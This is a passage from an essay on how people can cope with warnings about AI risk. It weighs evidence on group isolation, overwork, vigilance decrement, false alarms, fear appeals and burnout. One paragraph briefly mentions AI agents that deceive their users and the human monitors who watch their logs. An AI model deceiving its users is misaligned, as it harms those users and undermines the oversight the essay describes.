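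Brennan's account of the Zizians is weaker still. The Associated Press and other news organisations have linked this small group to six deaths. Brennan says the group has no former members and that anything about its internal dynamics is speculative, but then states firmly that an unusual theory of decision-making caused the violence. The explanation may be right, but the evidence doesn't justify that much certainty.

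Better evidence supports one of Brennan's remedies, which is to check beliefs with people outside the group. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The others in the room were working for him and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the students made about a quarter as many mistakes.

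Judging the length of a line on a card is much simpler than judging a forecast about AI, and Asch's students had no loyalty to the strangers around them. Both differences suggest that a group would be harder to resist in real life, though they don't show that one critic would help as much. The civil servant should at least have someone to ask who has no stake in the cause. Brennan advises choosing someone whom nobody in the group introduced.

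Outsiders can make the isolation worse. Leverage's staff found they had to defend their employer at parties, so they went to fewer. Brennan suggests that friends of someone in a troubled group should keep seeing them and talk about ordinary things.

### No time to think

Some people call AI an emergency and put much of their normal life on hold. Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and whether anyone knows what to do about it. Skipping a night's sleep makes sense if the danger will be over in five hours, but not if it will last a year. If nobody knows what will help, it is usually unwise to give up the reading, friendships and odd skills that might turn out to be useful. The table applies this to the civil servant.

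| | She knows what would help | She doesn't know what would help |
|---|---|---|
| She has a day | Stay up to correct the faulty clause | Ring people who may know, then get some sleep |
| She has several years | Work steadily and protect her health | Live fairly normally, learn widely and try things out |

Salamon placed AI near the bottom right of the table. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was only a couple of years away, or more than 30, but she was confident that people knew little about how to make AI safe. Karnofsky's 2025 list of projects has moved some people to the left, though even they are seldom working on a problem that will be over by tomorrow.

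She also distinguished healthy responses to danger from unhealthy ones. Some people treat a danger as a wake-up call and start exercising, repairing friendships and attempting more original work. Others live on stimulants and say they have no time to read a textbook. Many people had told her that working on AI safety or effective altruism had left them unable to have serious hobbies. One reader of her essay admitted to finding emergencies attractive because a fire leaves no choices to weigh up.

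Overwork is especially risky if the work might do harm. *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) argues that people who push hard towards a goal distort the evidence to justify it and have less time to reconsider. It quotes Karnofsky, who thinks the odds that his own field's work does good rather than harm are probably worse than 51 to 49.

Suppose someone's work has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing harm, and that an hour of harmful work cancels out an hour of good work. If she works 60 hours a week, her expected contribution is 60 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 1.2 hours of good work. If cutting back to 40 hours gave her time to think, and that raised her chance of doing good to 52%, her expected contribution would be 40 × (0.52 − 0.48) = 1.6 hours, a third more than before.

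The calculation changes if someone already knows the work is useful. An engineer fixing a hole in a company's security has little reason to doubt that she should fix it, and working extra hours would get it done sooner. The essay contains no data on how much effort distorts judgement, and its author isn't sure how much people should reduce their effort. Its advice is most useful to people who campaign or make policy, where a mistaken direction can undo much of their work.

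*Import AI 458* (2026) is the text of a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at Oxford in May. In it he asks how to come to terms with living through a period of transformative technology. He thinks people can either explore the future, by finding out what AI can do and what they want from it, or retreat from the present by dismissing it. His example is his own newsletter, for which he has spent ten years reading and summarising AI research papers. He had an AI system draw graphs from the papers the newsletter cited, turned this into a process it could repeat, and asked for 20 more graphs. The system read a few hundred papers and produced the graphs, some of them from research he had never seen. He then read some of the new sources.

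Clark's answer fits well with Salamon's, because the hobby he kept up for a decade made the tool so useful to him. Using a technology is also a good cure for vague dread, since the user learns what it does badly as well as what it does well. But Clark's lecture is one man's testimony, and he helped found a company that sells the technology he recommends exploring. His answer is also less help to someone who explores AI all day and can't stop thinking about it. Clark himself went back to therapy, and he says an AI system persuaded him to.

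### Watching for too long

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a test in which people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, equal steps for two hours and responded whenever it took a double step. In the results he published in 1948, they missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for so long without making mistakes.

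Tiredness may not be the whole explanation. *Beyond detection rate* points out that a simple count of missed signals can't separate poorer attention from a change in how willing people are to report what they see. A watcher who has learned that double steps are rare may notice one, doubt what she saw and not report it.

The experiment applies most directly to people who monitor computer systems. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes security analysts who have to investigate a stream of alerts, most of them false. Someone who reads the logs of AI agents all day, looking for the rare agent that is deceiving its users, has a similar job. The nurse who reads about AI for four hours a year doesn't, and we can't infer from a decline over two hours what happens to people who follow a subject for ten years.

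Breaks help people stay vigilant. *The vigilance decrement* reports an early experiment in which people responded more and more slowly during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes but improved after an interruption. A company should therefore rotate the people who watch its agents.

Some direct evidence also supports checking at set times in daily life. In 2015 the psychologists Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn had 124 adults check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. The participants felt less stressed in the week with limits. The study was short, and email is less frightening than news about AI, but a compulsive reader of AI news would need to make almost the same change. The reviews that the nurse and the legislator have already scheduled would protect them in the same way.

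### Too many warnings

Even an alert public may stop responding if too many warnings prove false. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

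A later study found no such effect on behaviour. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and reported in 2019 that neither their county's false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took shelter. Most people didn't know how often their local warnings were wrong. The first study counted casualties and the second relied on what people said they did, so the question remains open.

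A tornado warning expires within an hour or so, and then everyone can see whether a tornado came. Most warnings about AI have no expiry date, which makes them harder to discredit but also harder to learn from. The warning that humanity might not be here in five years is an exception. If people are still here in 2031, the warning won't have been false, because it only said "might", but many listeners will remember it as a false alarm. A forecaster who gives a probability and says what she expects to see along the way is easier to judge fairly.

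Whether people should act on a warning also depends on how much they would have to give up. They can sensibly go down to the cellar for a warning that is wrong three times out of four, because that takes only 20 minutes, but they shouldn't leave their careers because of a warning that is just as unreliable.

### What fear does

Jonas thought people had to feel afraid before they would act for the sake of the distant future. Psychologists have tested a more modest version of this idea many times. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers, with 27,372 participants in total, on messages designed to frighten people into changing their attitudes or behaviour. On average the messages worked, with an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of people in the comparison groups. The researchers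 found no type of audience or message for which fear reliably backfired.

The messages worked better when they told people they could do something effective, and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. A poster that shows a diseased lung and gives the address of a screening clinic does both. Karnofsky's essay does neither for most readers, since it offers few definite actions and asks for attention over many years. If the findings carry over to AI, frightening people about it will do more good when the speaker can also name a bill for them to support.

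These findings may not carry over completely, because much of the research is about health, where the danger is familiar and doctors know what to recommend. The research also measured whether messages persuaded people, not whether people judged the danger well. A frightening message might win support for a bad law as easily as for a good one.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But people can report concern in a survey without being distressed, and few of these people had read a case for vigilance.

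In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in June 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, described a survey of people working on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Among those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had experienced some burnout and 54% felt anxious or worried about the work. About 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

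These figures can't show that believing in a pivotal time caused the strain. People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer, and the survey had no comparison group. Other ambitious young people report similar problems. When *Nature* surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Long hours and insecure jobs may explain much of the strain that people who work on AI risk attribute to fear of the end of the world.

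Greenberg distinguishes concern from hypervigilance, a state in which the body prepares for immediate, drastic action. Staying in that state is unhealthy and can even disturb digestion. He compares someone who does so to an athlete who trains at full effort every day and gets injured. He also thinks therapists' usual advice to reconsider the evidence is little use to people who have already examined it and still think the danger is real. They need to learn to rest without giving up that belief.

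### The cost of not watching

Ignoring the subject may not be safer, because people who ignored other warnings did great harm. In Vienna in the 1840s, about 7% of mothers in one maternity clinic died after giving birth. *Ethical Design Patterns* recounts that the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had abundant data showing that far fewer would die if doctors washed their hands in a chlorinated lime solution. The hospital didn't adopt the practice permanently, and he lost his post.

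Alarm did damage here too. Semmelweis became increasingly agitated, and others eventually had him committed to an asylum, where he died. Gustav Michaelis, one of the few doctors who believed him, killed himself out of guilt over the patients he thought he had infected. But far more mothers died than doctors, and the mothers had no say in whether their doctors paid attention.

A reader of Salamon's essay adds the examples of cigarettes and leaded petrol, which governments failed to control until the damage was enormous. American public health experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Clark cites Covid, when societies that acted too late could only react.

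Like Li Si's speech, these warnings are remembered because they came true, so they show that complacency can be disastrous but not how often it is. The cases suggest that the two kinds of harm fall on different people. Anxiety and exhaustion mainly hurt the vigilant person, who can reduce them by watching less often and seeing friends. Complacency among officials and companies hurts other people, and only more attention can correct it. The exception is when vigilant people break moral rules for the sake of the future, because they can then harm others as careless people might.

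Cegłowski begins his talk with an example of people who avoided both mistakes. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists at Los Alamos took the question seriously without abandoning everything else to worry about it. They did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

No single calculation can settle how dangerous AI is, because the systems keep changing and the laws that govern them are poorly understood. But people can still look for a simple test before they decide how worried to be. For example, the Vienna doctors who doubted Semmelweis's claim that handwashing saved patients could have washed their hands for a month and counted the deaths.
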